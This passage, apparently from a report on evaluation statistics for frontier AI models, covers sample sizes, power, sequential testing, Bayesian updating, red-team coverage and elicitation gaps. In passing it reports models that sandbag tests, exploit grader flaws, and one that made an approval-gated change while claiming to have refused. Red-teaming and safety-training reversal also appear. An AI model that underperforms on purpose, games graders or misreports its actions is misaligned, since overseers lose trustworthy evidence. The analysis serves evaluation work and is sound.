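To have at least a 90% chance of clearing a model with a true success rate of 5%, the company needs 44 tasks and can allow up to four successes. The same test clears a model with a 10% rate only slightly more than half the time. Raising that chance to 90% would take about 110 tasks, and for a model with a 15% rate, the same chance would take about 500. The number of tasks needed rises roughly with the inverse square of the distance between the model's true success rate and the threshold.

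Oddly, a company that plans to allow no successes is better off with 14 tasks than with 20. Both designs satisfy the 5% limit, and a model at 5% passes the shorter one 49% of the time instead of 36%. The longer test is stricter than it needs to be, because 20 tasks are too few to allow one success and more than enough to allow none. (Of course, the company has to choose 14 before it sees any results.)

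The company should therefore decide in advance how high a harmless model's success rate can be for the test to still be likely to clear it. The previous model's score is a reasonable starting point. If the company expects the new model to succeed about 12% of the time, a test designed to clear models that succeed 5% of the time will usually fail to clear it, and the company will be under pressure to loosen the rule after seeing the score.

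Under the ordinary null hypothesis, that the model is at or below the threshold, the company has to choose a level above the threshold that the test should detect. With 20 tasks and an alarm at eight successes, the test would detect a model with a 40% success rate about 58% of the time, and a model with a 30% success rate only 23% of the time. Testing the second model would therefore usually produce a report of "no significant evidence" of the capability, even though its success rate is one and a half times the threshold.

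Bukkapatnam and Karuturi derive exact power curves of this kind for their one-sided test. They judge the published negative results against the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims, because the same data can be adequate for one claim but far too weak for another. Zero successes in 20 trials is decent evidence that a rate is below 20%, but almost no evidence that it is below 1%, since a model with a rate of exactly 1% would produce that result 82% of the time.

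*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) does similar calculations for tests that try to get harmful outputs from a model. AdvBench, a widely used benchmark, has 520 prompts. A model that produces harmful outputs at a rate of 0.1% has a 59% chance of producing none across 520 prompts. At a rate of 1%, the chance is 0.5%. Whether 520 prompts are enough depends on which rate would be a concern.

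Kaur also separates bounding one model's rate from comparing two models, which is much harder. Ruling out a rate of 1% takes 299 prompts without a harmful output. Detecting a drop from 1% to 0.5% between two models, with 80% power, takes about 3,679 prompts per model. When rates are low, a few hundred prompts are therefore far too few for developers to clear a new model by comparing it with an older one. Kaur asks evaluators to specify, before testing, the smallest effect they want to detect, and to report their power to detect it.

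### Normal approximations in small tests

The confidence interval formula most people learn relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent results follow a bell curve. For a success rate s over n trials, the standard error is √(s(1 − s)/n), and the interval extends about two standard errors on each side of s.

The formula fails badly in the case that matters most for clearance, when a model completes no tasks. In that case s is zero, so the standard error and the upper bound are also zero. A company that trusted the formula could run 20 tasks, see no successes and conclude that it had ruled out a success rate of 1%, or even one in a million.

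Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show the interval collapsing in this way on a real tool-use benchmark with 20 questions. They also simulated tests of between three and 100 questions with known true success rates, and counted how often each type of interval contained the true rate. The standard 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer. A version of the formula that adjusts for clusters of related questions was also unreliable in small samples.

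A Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, an approximation that doesn't collapse to zero width when a model scores zero, works well for describing a model's performance. Both are preferable for that purpose to the exact bound, which is usually wider than necessary. For a clearance, however, the company has promised to limit its error at one particular rate, the threshold, and an interval that is accurate on average can allow more error than that. Suppose the threshold is 20% and a model completes one of the 20 tasks. The one-sided Wilson bound is 19.6%, so the company would clear the model. But a model whose true rate is exactly 20% scores one or zero 6.9% of the time. The exact bound is 21.6%, so the company would not clear the model. The exact bound is wider because it guarantees that the error stays under 5%.

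### Stopping early

Running more tasks after an inconclusive result is risky unless the company planned for it. Suppose the company uses the table of designs above as a series of checkpoints, checking the score after 14, 22, 30, 37 and 44 tasks and clearing the model the first time the score is low enough. Each checkpoint on its own has less than a 5% chance of clearing a model exactly at the threshold, but the overall chance of clearing that model across all five is about 11%.

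In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) note that someone who keeps checking a p-value indefinitely is certain to reject a true null. They study audits in which the tester chooses the next case and decides when to stop as the audit proceeds. To avoid this problem, they treat testing as a series of bets. The tester starts with a stake of 1 and bets against the null on every trial. If the null is true, the bets don't favor the tester, so the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The tester can therefore check the stake after every trial and reject the null if it reaches 20.

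For Osprey's threshold, the company could bet that the true rate is 5% rather than 20%. Each failed task multiplies the stake by 0.95/0.80, or about 1.19, and each success multiplies it by 0.05/0.20, or 0.25. If the true rate is 20%, the average multiplier is 0.8 × 1.1875 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 1, so the company can't expect to gain. A model that fails 18 tasks in a row raises the stake from 1 to above 20 and passes. For each success, the model needs about eight more failures to pass. The company also needs a rule for giving up. If it stops when the stake falls below 0.1, a model with a true rate of 5% has at most a 10% chance of being rejected.

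This is Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, from the 1940s. Testing a model with a 5% success rate takes roughly 30 tasks on average, compared with 44 in the fixed design. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report average reductions in testing of up to 40% when the capability is absent. A single test can still run past 44 tasks, especially for a model between the two rates, so the company needs extra tasks ready. It must also choose the two rates and the stopping points beforehand.

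Audits by Zhou, Vossler and colleagues sometimes reached a conclusion with as few as 20 observations, but the conclusion differs from Osprey's. Their testers look for groups of inputs on which a system performs badly. Failing to find one shows only that the system passed that audit, unless the tester's strategy would eventually have found any such group that existed. A company that picks tasks adaptively, looking for a weakness or a hidden skill, can't treat the success rate on those tasks as an estimate for tasks in general.

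### Several capabilities at once

A company that tests Osprey for ten dangerous capabilities has ten chances to make a mistake. Whether it needs to correct for this depends on what it does with the results.

Suppose first that it treats each capability separately and drops the safeguards for every capability that passes. If Osprey were exactly at the threshold for all ten, each test had a 5% error rate and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false negative would be 1 − 0.95^10, or 40%. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error by the number of tests, giving each test a limit of 0.5%. Clearing a model with a true success rate of 5% at least nine times in ten then takes 74 tasks per capability instead of 44. With only 20 tasks per capability, a score of zero would meet the corrected limit only if there were no more than four capabilities.

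Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also derive a less strict correction based on the Simes test, which compares the smallest p-value with the Bonferroni limit, the next smallest with twice that limit, and so on. A Simes test alone shows only that at least one capability is below its threshold, so a company needs a further step to identify which.

Now suppose the company releases Osprey only if it passes all ten tests. No correction is necessary. If Osprey's cyber capability is above the threshold, the company can wrongly release it only if the cyber test misses that capability, and the chance of a miss is at most 5%. The other nine tests can't raise the chance of a wrongful release, because they can only block the release.

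Requiring a model to pass every test makes a harmless model more likely to be denied clearance. If Osprey's true rate is 5% for every capability, it passes each 44-task test 93% of the time, but passes all ten only about half the time if the results are independent. Raising the chance of passing all ten to 90% would take about 70 tasks per capability.

The two cases can overlap. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) describes a document-reading system that may work without human review only if several error bounds are all low enough. The paper calls for a correction such as Bonferroni's when all the bounds must hold simultaneously. If a developer makes one release decision but also publishes ten upper bounds, the decision needs no correction, but the bounds need one if a reader relies on all ten at once.

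This assumes the reversed null, under which the correction limits the risk of missing a capability. Under the ordinary null, a Bonferroni correction limits false alarms and makes missed capabilities more likely. With ten capabilities and 20 tasks each, it would raise the score that triggers an alarm from eight successes to ten. The chance of detecting a model that succeeds on 40% of tasks would drop from 58% to 24%. A developer could adopt this correction to be more rigorous and end up with a less sensitive test.

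Even a single capability may need several tests if the threshold has to hold in several settings, such as attacks on different kinds of network. In *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, Wu, Sima and Szpankowski work out when a limited set of tests can support a guarantee for every setting. The number of tests needed depends on a statistical measure of how much the settings differ. An average across settings is easier to bound, but it could hide one in which the model is dangerous.

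### Risk over successive releases

A 5% error rate applies to one test of one model. If a company tested ten models, all exactly at the threshold, each on fresh tasks, it would have a 40% chance of clearing at least one. The total risk depends on how many of the tested models are at or above the threshold, because a model below it can't produce a false negative. The 40% figure therefore doesn't apply to every company with ten releases.

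If capability rises quickly, the company's models may not spend long just above the threshold, where a false clearance is most likely. With the 44-task test, a model at 20% has a 4.4% chance of being cleared, but a model at 25% has only a 0.7% chance. The risk accumulates when many models are close to the threshold, which could happen if a developer releases frequent small updates.

If the company reuses the same tasks, its errors are no longer independent, because tasks that are unusually hard for this family of models may lead it to wrongly clear one model after another. The chance of at least one false negative is then lower than 40%, but a company that makes the error once is likely to repeat it.

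Retesting increases the risk of wrongly clearing a model. A company might test five versions of a model during training and release whichever one passes. If all five are at the threshold and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is up to 23%, even with a 5% error rate per test. To keep the overall risk at 5%, the company could divide it among the tests in advance, allowing 1% for each. It would then have to count every test it ran, including those the model failed.

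## How far a clean result should change belief

The error limits in the previous section describe how often a test wrongly clears a dangerous model. If Osprey is exactly at its threshold, a test with a 5% limit clears it at most one time in 20. Once the company has cleared Osprey, it wants to know how likely Osprey is to be dangerous, and the 5% limit is not that probability. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) compares these two kinds of confidence for self-driving cars and warns that they have "radically different meanings", although people base decisions on either.

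### From an error rate to a probability

Suppose a test has a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 95%, meaning it correctly clears 95% of models that are below the threshold. The table shows the results when developers apply it to 1,000 models.

| | If 10% of models are above the threshold | If 50% are |
|---|---|---|
| Models above the threshold | 100 | 500 |
| Of these, wrongly cleared | 40 | 200 |
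| Models below the threshold, correctly cleared | 855 | 475 |
| Share of cleared models that are above the threshold | 4.5% | 30% |

The same clean result from the same test leaves a 4.5% risk in one case and a 30% risk in the other. The 4.5% is low in large part because the risk was only 10% before the test, which roughly halved it.

The calculation is an application of Bayes' rule, which is simplest in odds. A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9, or 0.11. To update the odds that a model is above the threshold, the company multiplies them by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if the model is above the threshold divided by its probability if the model is below. For a clean result,

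likelihood ratio = (1 − sensitivity) ÷ specificity

which here is 0.40 ÷ 0.95, or 0.42. A ratio of 1 means the result is worthless, and a ratio near zero means it is strong evidence of safety. Doctors use the same formula for negative test results. *Questioning the "SPIN and SNOUT" rule in clinical testing* points out that the ratio doesn't depend on how common the disease is, so a doctor can combine it with any starting probability.

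That starting probability, the prior, rises as models approach a threshold. A company whose last ten models were all far below the threshold can't assume that the eleventh is just as unlikely to exceed it. The tests may get weaker at the same time. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes a risk report in which Anthropic said it was less confident in its assessment than before, because its most concrete task-based evaluations "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". The prior then rises while the likelihood ratio moves toward 1.

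Nobody can look up the prior for a new model. Medicine has the same difficulty, and *Subjectivity of pre-test probability value* discusses the controversy over letting a diagnosis depend on a doctor's initial judgment. Conservative Bayesian inference is one way to limit the subjectivity, and *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) applies it to safety-critical software. The assessor states only a small part of a prior, such as "I am 50% sure that the failure rate is at most 5%". The method finds the most pessimistic conclusion that any prior fitting that statement allows.

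For Heron, whose threshold was a 10% success rate, the worst case puts half the probability at exactly 5% and half just above 10%. If Heron had completed none of its 20 tasks, the company could be at least 75% sure that Heron's success rate was no higher than 10%. If the company had started out 90% sure instead of 50%, it would end up 96% sure.

### Zero harmful outputs in n prompts

Kaur applies likelihood ratios to red-team tests, which try to provoke harmful outputs. The calculation compares two hypotheses: the model's harm rate is at an elevated level, u, or at an acceptable level, s. Kaur usually sets s at half of u. A model with harm rate p gets through n independent prompts without a harmful output with probability (1 − p)^n, so the likelihood ratio of a clean sheet is

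[(1 − u) ÷ (1 − s)]^n

For the 520 prompts of AdvBench, with u at 1% and s at 0.5%, this comes to 0.073. Someone who thought the two hypotheses equally likely would then give the elevated rate a probability of 7%. With rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, the ratio is 0.77, and the same person would give it 44%. The clean result is much weaker evidence in the second case because a model with either rate would often produce nothing harmful in 520 prompts.

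The formula can also be run backward to find how many clean prompts would bring the ratio down to a chosen level, τ:

n ≈ −ln(τ) ÷ (u − s)

At an elevated rate of 1%, it takes 138 clean prompts to halve the odds and 458 to cut them tenfold. The number of prompts needed grows in proportion to the harm's rarity, so with a limited budget, a clean result gives little evidence about harms below a certain rate. Kaur takes 100,000 independent prompts as the limit. If the elevated rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, clean results on all of them would not halve the odds.

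Software engineers faced this problem decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. Even seeing one failure would take about 1.1 million years of testing with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

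### One failure against a clean sheet

Suppose the model produces exactly one harmful output in 520 prompts. The likelihood ratio is then

(u ÷ s) × [(1 − u) ÷ (1 − s)]^(n − 1)

The harmful output doubles the odds of the elevated rate, and the 519 clean prompts reduce them. The table shows the resulting probability for someone who started at 50%.

| Elevated and acceptable rates | Probability of the elevated rate after a clean sheet | After one harmful output |
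|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 7% | 13% |
| 0.5% and 0.25% | 21% | 35% |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 44% | 61% |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | 49% | 66% |

Kaur calculates that for 520 prompts, one harmful output and a clean result are equally strong evidence when the elevated rate is about 0.13%. The clean result is weaker evidence below that rate but stronger above it, which Kaur presents as an answer to critics who think safety benchmarks are close to worthless.

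The finding is less striking than it sounds. Against a harm rate of about 0.27%, one harmful output in 520 prompts is no evidence either way, and against higher rates it favors the acceptable hypothesis, as the top two rows show. A model with a 1% harm rate should produce about five harmful outputs, so seeing only one is reassuring, as Kaur acknowledges. The two results support opposite hypotheses, with the clean result being the stronger evidence, only for harm rates between 0.13% and 0.27%.

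The comparison also concerns how often a model does something. If the question is whether the model can do it at all, one reproducible example nearly settles it, and a test that finds no examples is almost no evidence that the model can't.

### An audit of eight test suites

Comparing two models' harm rates takes far more prompts than bounding one model's rate. Kaur checked whether eight widely used test suites, the largest of which has 2,100 prompts, were big enough to detect a drop in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%, or to rule out a rate of 1%.

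None of the suites reached 80% power for the comparison. Power ranged from 15% for XSTest, which has 250 prompts, to 59% for SafetyBench, the largest suite. Yet seven of the eight were big enough for a clean run to rule out a 1% harm rate. A developer could therefore be right to say that its new model's harm rate is below 1% but wrong to say that the model is safer than its old one. None of the suites could rule out a rate of 0.1%. A model with that rate has a 73% chance of giving no harmful responses to StrongREJECT's 313 prompts.

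Kaur's audit takes only the number of prompts from each of eight suites and assumes the harm rates, so it doesn't show how good the prompts are. The suites also measure different things. The 250 XSTest prompts are safe and test whether a model refuses too much, while SafetyBench is a multiple-choice exam.

### Why a test that separates models well needs few trials

A below-threshold result is weak evidence that a model is safe if a dangerous model would probably have produced one too. Running more prompts strengthens the evidence slowly. It is usually better to find a procedure on which a dangerous model would rarely score below the threshold.

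In one of Kaur's illustrations, a red-team campaign succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. A single failed campaign then has a likelihood ratio of 0.10 ÷ 0.90, or 0.11. A fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean results to provide equally strong evidence at a harm rate of 0.1%. But if the campaign succeeded against 85% of acceptable models instead of 10%, the ratio would be 0.67, and five failed campaigns would be slightly weaker evidence than one failure in the first case. The attack success rate that red-teamers often report is 90% in both cases.

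Each campaign counts as one trial, even if it contains a hundred attempts, because the expert chooses each attempt after seeing the result of the last one. Counting the attempts separately would greatly overstate the strength of the evidence.

False alarms should be rare in capability tests, because a model that can't break into a network seldom does so by accident. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is then roughly one minus the sensitivity. To measure the sensitivity, evaluators need a positive control, a reference model known to have the capability. Kaur says laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their procedures succeed on them.

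A short trial on the control can't show that a procedure is highly sensitive. If the procedure detects the capability in all ten trials, its sensitivity could still be as low as 74% at 95% confidence, and a clean result on the new model might reduce the odds that it has the capability only about fourfold. Showing that the sensitivity is above 95% would take 59 straight successes at the same confidence level. Even then, the estimate applies to models that resemble the control, and it would be too high for a model that deliberately underperforms when tested.

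Some evidence has no control. According to the *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, Anthropic based one determination about its Claude Opus 4.6 model mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because the model had saturated most of the relevant tests. To calculate a likelihood ratio for the survey, Anthropic would need to know how often 16 employees would say no about a model that could do the work.

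Sensitivity can be very low when evaluators run each task once. In *No Task Fails Every Time*, Khurdi (2026) had AI agents repeat business-software tasks and compared the database before and after each run to check for damage. Among the 13 pairs of model and task that ever produced damage in the development set, a single run was clean 80% of the time. With this miss rate, one clean run has a likelihood ratio of about 0.8, which lowers a 50% suspicion to 44%. The true miss rate is probably higher, because a pair that very rarely does damage may have done none during the study and so been left out of the 13. In five pairs that Khurdi had held back, the miss rate was 57.5%, but Khurdi had required at least eight pairs for a confirmation and reports that result as underpowered.

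### Independence, scoring and unknown rates

Kaur's formulas assume independent trials. Similar prompts provide less information, for the reasons given earlier about families of tasks, and published results often omit the details needed to correct for this. Kaur's example is the 2023 model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which lists four harmful cases among 328 prompts. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses.

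Dependence between test results can weaken a clean result or even turn it into evidence against clearing a model. Salako and Zhao show that when an assessor starts with too little confidence in a system and suspects that test results are correlated, a long enough run of clean results will eventually lower that confidence. Suppose Heron either has a success rate of 0.1%, or is highly capable but has been tested in an environment with an even chance of being broken throughout. A run of 100 failed tasks has a probability of 90% under the first explanation and about 50% under the second, so it favors the harmless one. For 1,000 failed tasks, the figures are 37% and 50%. Even a weak model would probably have succeeded at least once by then, so a broken environment becomes the better explanation.

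The scoring rule matters too, because it defines what counts as harm. Kaur's limits hold for any fixed rule, but changing the rule changes the harm rate. In Khurdi's experiment, one family of models made a change that required approval while claiming to have refused. A grader reading the transcript would have recorded a safe refusal. With a better detector, evaluators might find that a supposedly rare harm is common enough to test for, which they could not learn by adding prompts.

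Nobody knows the rate of rare catastrophes. Kaur argues that if the rate of a chemical, biological or nuclear harm falls below the limit, clean results can't establish that the harm is absent, and developers will need other kinds of evidence. Kaur doesn't assert that any particular harm falls below the limit.

Researchers have begun to estimate how often rare behavior occurs without waiting to observe it. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to 1.6% of 313 dangerous requests when asked once, but to 74% of them at least once in 10,000 tries. They also altered models to misbehave more often and corrected for the alteration. If an altered model gives a harmful answer one time in ten, and is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give each such answer, the original's rate is one in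 10,000. With this method, 500 samples were enough to estimate rates of that size.

Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, amplified failures by reversing the changes that safety training made. They estimated rates down to about one in 100,000 from roughly 1,000 labeled outputs, where direct sampling can take hundreds of thousands. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the directly measured rate. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) extrapolates from small tests to large deployments. When it used 900 samples to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of its misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten.

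Kaur had said that the limit would move if someone found a way to test for rarer harms without a proportional increase in testing. These methods appear to do that for a known kind of failure on known prompts. But they estimate how often a model does something on given prompts, and someone still has to find those prompts. The methods that alter a model also need access to its internal workings or its full output probabilities, which outside evaluators often lack.

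### From harmful outputs to capabilities

Kaur studies how often a model produces something harmful, which depends partly on whether it refuses. A capability evaluation measures how often a model succeeds when it tries. The likelihood ratio works the same way for both, but the rates are very different. Thresholds for success on hard tasks may be 10% or 20%, far above the rates at which clean results are weak evidence. If Osprey had failed all 20 of its tasks, the likelihood ratio for a 20% success rate against a 10% rate would have been 0.09, which is stronger evidence than many hundreds of clean prompts provide about a harm rate of 0.1%.

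Osprey actually completed three tasks, a score of 15%. That is below the threshold, but a model at 20% is slightly more likely to get this score than a model at 10%, by a ratio of 1.08. A company would therefore have been wrong to find the score reassuring.

The ratio also depends on which harmless rate the company compares with the threshold. Heron completed one task in 20. Comparing its 10% threshold with a rate of 5% gives a ratio of 0.72, which is weak evidence of safety. Comparing it with 1% gives 1.6, which is weak evidence of danger, because a model at 1% would probably have completed nothing. Companies should therefore choose the comparison before testing, or spread their prior over all the possible rates.

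Kaur's lower limit doesn't apply to most capability tests, but it would apply if a threat involved many thousands of attempts that each took few resources, and only one had to succeed. The methods for amplifying rare failures may not work for capability tests at all. Reversing safety training can bring out something the model already knows how to do, but getting a model to succeed more often at a long intrusion would mean making it more skilled.

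### How the costs set the standard

In odds, the previous section's rule for acceptable risk is to clear a model only if the odds of danger are at most 1 to L, where a missed capability is L times as bad as a false alarm. Kaur derives the same rule and uses the prior to work out how strong the evidence has to be:

required likelihood ratio = 1 ÷ (L × prior odds)

A clean result on the earlier test with 60% sensitivity has a likelihood ratio of 0.42. If a missed capability is 19 times as bad as a false alarm and the prior probability that the model has the capability is 10%, clearing the model requires a ratio of 0.47 or lower, so one clean result is enough. If the prior is 50%, the ratio must be 0.05 or lower, and the company would need four independent clean results of the same strength. A company that keeps its testing standard fixed while its models approach the threshold therefore accepts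 more risk with each release.

With L at 100 and even prior odds, the ratio has to reach 0.01. That takes 915 clean prompts at a harm rate of 1%, and 92,097 at 0.01%. Success rates require far fewer trials. Heron would have to fail 86 tasks in a row to show that its rate was 5% rather than 10%, and Osprey would have to fail 40 in a row to show 10% rather than 20%.

Neither L nor the prior is known exactly. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) uses the same product of prior odds and cost ratio to decide how many votes a proposal should need. It recommends working out a plausible range and checking whether the decision changes within it. Suppose one adviser thinks the prior is 5% and L is 10, and another thinks they are 20% and 100. The first would clear the model without any test. The second would want a likelihood ratio of 0.04, which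 requires evidence about ten times as strong as the clean result provides. The company can try to settle the disagreement by argument or run a test strong enough to satisfy both.

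## Errors that more testing of the same kind does not remove

More tasks make a test stronger only if each task gives the model a fair chance to show what it can do. A model that has the skill can still fail because of a poor prompt, a faulty task or a budget that ran out too soon, and that failure scores zero, just as a real lack of skill would.

Some faults in an evaluation bias its score. Averaging repeated results reduces random error because some come out too high and others too low, but it does not remove an error that is always in the same direction. Most of these faults lower the score, so they cause false negatives.

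Scores can also be too high when a model passes by exploiting a flaw in the grading program, which doesn't show that it has the skill. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the nonprofit uses language models and keyword searches to flag suspicious runs, and several people then review them and correct the scores.

### A narrow interval around the wrong value

Suppose a company tests a model called Harrier on network-intrusion tasks, with a threshold of 30%. With the best available prompt and tools, Harrier would complete 40% of such tasks, so the company should not clear it. With the company's set-up, however, Harrier completes only 20% on average. The company applies the bound rule at a 5% error rate, clearing a model only if the upper confidence bound is below the threshold.

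| Tasks | Most successes that still pass | 95% interval for a score of 20% | Chance of clearing Harrier | Chance with full elicitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 9 | 10–34% | 44% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 22 | 13–29% | 74% | Under 0.1% |
| 500 | 132 | 17–24% | Over 99.9% | Practically zero |

With 50 tasks, the company is slightly more likely than not to withhold clearance, but only because the test is imprecise. With 500, it is almost certain to clear a dangerous model, and its interval of 17–24% is far below the true value of 40%. Adding tasks reduces the risk of an error due to chance, but it makes this error more likely.

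Nothing is wrong with the statistics, because Harrier's success rate under this set-up really is about 20%. If the company knew that its set-up halved the score, it could double the result or clear only models whose bound was below 15%. It doesn't know the fraction, though, and the fraction can differ from one model or task to the next. (A safety buffer, which triggers action at a lower score than the threshold itself, helps only if it is at least as large as the shortfall.)

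### Weak elicitation

Elicitation is everything testers do to bring out a model's best performance. For an agent, much of this work goes into the scaffold, the program that gives the model tools and manages its steps. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a model does in a test and what it could do with better elicitation.

In an early case recounted by Barnett and Thiergart, CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark for finding and exploiting software flaws, reported that GPT-4 Turbo could exploit only 5% of the buffer overflows in the test. A buffer overflow is a flaw that lets an attacker write data outside the memory set aside for it. Project Naptime later put the same model in a new scaffold, and it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when it could try several times. A company with a threshold between 5% and 71% would have reached opposite verdicts about the same model from these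 two results.

*Frontier Lag* (2026), a study of how academic papers report what AI can do, cites METR's 2024 finding that, on certain agent tasks, differences in elicitation mattered much more than differences between model versions. If that holds for a company's own tests, comparing a new model with an older one is risky unless both had equally good elicitation. An old scaffold that suits the older model could hide the new model's improvement. According to *Frontier Lag*, the elicitation gap also affects the academic literature, where publication delays and limited access to models can widen it.

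METR now treats elicitation as a separate stage of testing. It first runs the new model on a small development set to choose a scaffold and fix spurious failures, then runs it on a larger test set. Keeping the two sets apart matters because tuning the prompt on the test tasks could produce a set-up that worked unusually well on those tasks, which would bias the score upward. But the development set can only show which of the scaffolds METR tried works best, not how much better an untried one would be.

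Barnett and Thiergart deny that tests can put an upper bound on capability, but they accept that tests could, in principle, show that a current model doesn't help people misuse it. Evaluators would only need to draw out the model's skills better than any attacker would, not find everything it can do. They may also have advantages that attackers lack, such as access to a version without safety training or the ability to fine-tune the model on the dangerous task.

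A below-threshold result can set a useful upper bound on what outsiders with fewer resources than the evaluators could get from the model. The bound stops holding if the weights leak, because attackers can then fine-tune the model as well. It is also doubtful against a national intelligence service, whose abilities the evaluators can't easily judge. Nor does it apply to a model acting on its own, which might use skills that no human evaluator managed to draw out. Barnett and Thiergart think current tests fall well short of establishing even this limited bound.

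### Refusals and exhausted budgets

Many models refuse requests that look dangerous. A grader that checks only whether the model completed the task will count a refusal as a failure, even though the model never tried.

Osprey completed three of 20 tasks against a threshold of 20%. Suppose it failed 12 of the others and refused five. Its score is 15% if refusals count as failures and 20%, exactly the threshold, if the company leaves them out. If Osprey could have completed all five refused tasks, its score would have been 40%. Running 500 more tasks with the same share of refusals would leave the range from 15% to 40% just as wide. Leaving refusals out isn't a safe correction, because a model may be more likely to refuse the tasks it could do best.

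A refusal is also a poor guide to what a persistent user could get, because a model that refuses a request once may comply on a later try, as Angell and colleagues found. Evaluators usually avoid this problem by testing a version of the model that the developer hasn't trained to refuse.

Computing budgets create a similar gap in the data. Agents work within a limit on time or on tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. When a run hits the limit, the evaluator can't tell whether the model could have finished with more. Suppose a model makes 40 attempts, of which eight succeed, 12 end in a wrong answer and 20 run out of tokens. Its score is 20%, but it would have been 40% if the unfinished runs had succeeded at the same rate as the finished ones. The score with a larger budget would probably fall between the two, since harder tasks tend to take longer, but the company can find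 out only by raising the limit. METR checks whether each model had enough tokens before it publishes a result.

A company can also use more computing power to make extra attempts at each task. METR, which gives each model six independent runs at every task, tested GPT-5, released by OpenAI in 2025. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded on half of its runs at the mixed tasks, its average score would be 50%, but someone who could recognize a correct solution and keep the best of several attempts would get about 67%. Further attempts with the same set-up would raise that figure only if GPT-5 had some chance of succeeding on tasks it had always failed.

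The gains from extra attempts and better scaffolds therefore aren't interchangeable. Retrying helps on tasks that a model sometimes solves, while a better scaffold can also help on tasks that it never solved before.

### Broken tasks

Some tasks are impossible because of a missing file, a wrong answer key or a server that doesn't respond. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives the example of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models in which about 6.5% of the questions contain errors. A model therefore can't score much above 93% without cheating.

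Errors at that rate hardly matter when a model scores 40%, but they matter when a clearance depends on a short run of failures. If a model fails 14 tasks in a row, the upper bound on its success rate is 19%, just low enough to clear it under a 20% threshold. If four of those tasks were broken, the model failed only ten working tasks, which raises the bound to 26%, and the company should not have cleared it. If all 14 depended on the same broken server, the test provides no information about the model.

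The simplest check is whether anyone has completed the task. METR pays skilled programmers to attempt most of its tasks, and a human success shows that the task is possible, at least in the environment the human used. This check can't confirm that some of the hardest tasks are possible, because no human has completed them. METR also finds faults during testing. Its runs should take about a day, but in practice an evaluation takes at least one or two weeks, partly because tasks need repairs and the infrastructure breaks.

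### Tests that measure a substitute

Even when every task works and the elicitation is good, the tasks may not represent the capability that matters. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a model that answers 60% of a standard set of cybersecurity questions will probably do about as well on other questions from that set. That score does not show how well the model would attack a real network. Real conditions may allow approaches that the evaluators didn't think of, in which case the test score understates what the model can do.

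Companies often test a model separately on each skill that a dangerous project would require. A model that narrowly fails every test looks safe, but Barnett and Thiergart warn that it might learn what it lacks while working on the project, from instructions or examples in its context. A short test of each skill would not detect this.

A test can also overstate a model's ability. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often coding agents complete the company's own research tasks without help. The agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but on 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. A test made up only of monitoring tasks would have overstated the agents' success rate at writing such code by a factor of about three, however many tasks it contained.

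In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses this kind of data to argue that METR's benchmark and the forecasts built on it greatly overestimate how long a real research task AI can handle. METR's own work supports part of this criticism. The benchmark's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, and METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when graders judge the work as a whole instead of running an automatic check. For automated AI research, then, tidy tasks probably produce false alarms more often than false negatives. This may not hold for misuse, because an attacker can supply the judgment the model lacks and choose the easiest targets.

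### When the hard tests are missing

A test suite can also miss a capability because it has few tasks at the level where the capability shows. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* models this mathematically, using illustrative rather than measured numbers to show how the bias grows.

The model puts danger on a single scale, which runs from 0 to 10 in the examples. Each test probes one level. An AI system always fails tests above its true level and may also fail tests at or below it. The evaluators' estimate is the highest level at which the system passed a test, so it can be too low but never too high. A function r(u), the test sensitivity, describes how good the tests are around level u. If the system's true level is y, then

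P(estimate is at or below x) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from x to y

If r is a constant k, a system that is d levels past a threshold goes unnoticed with probability e^(−kd). A system one level past the threshold has a 14% chance of going unnoticed if k is 2 and a 61% chance if k is 0.5. On average, the estimate is about 1/k levels below the true level, which is half a level when k is 2 and two levels when k is 0.5.

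These two values of k reproduce the paper's main results. The threshold is at level 5, and capability rises by one level per time step. The table gives the chance that evaluators still haven't noticed the crossing when the system reaches level 10.

| Coverage by tests | Crossing missed with k = 2 | Crossing missed with k = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
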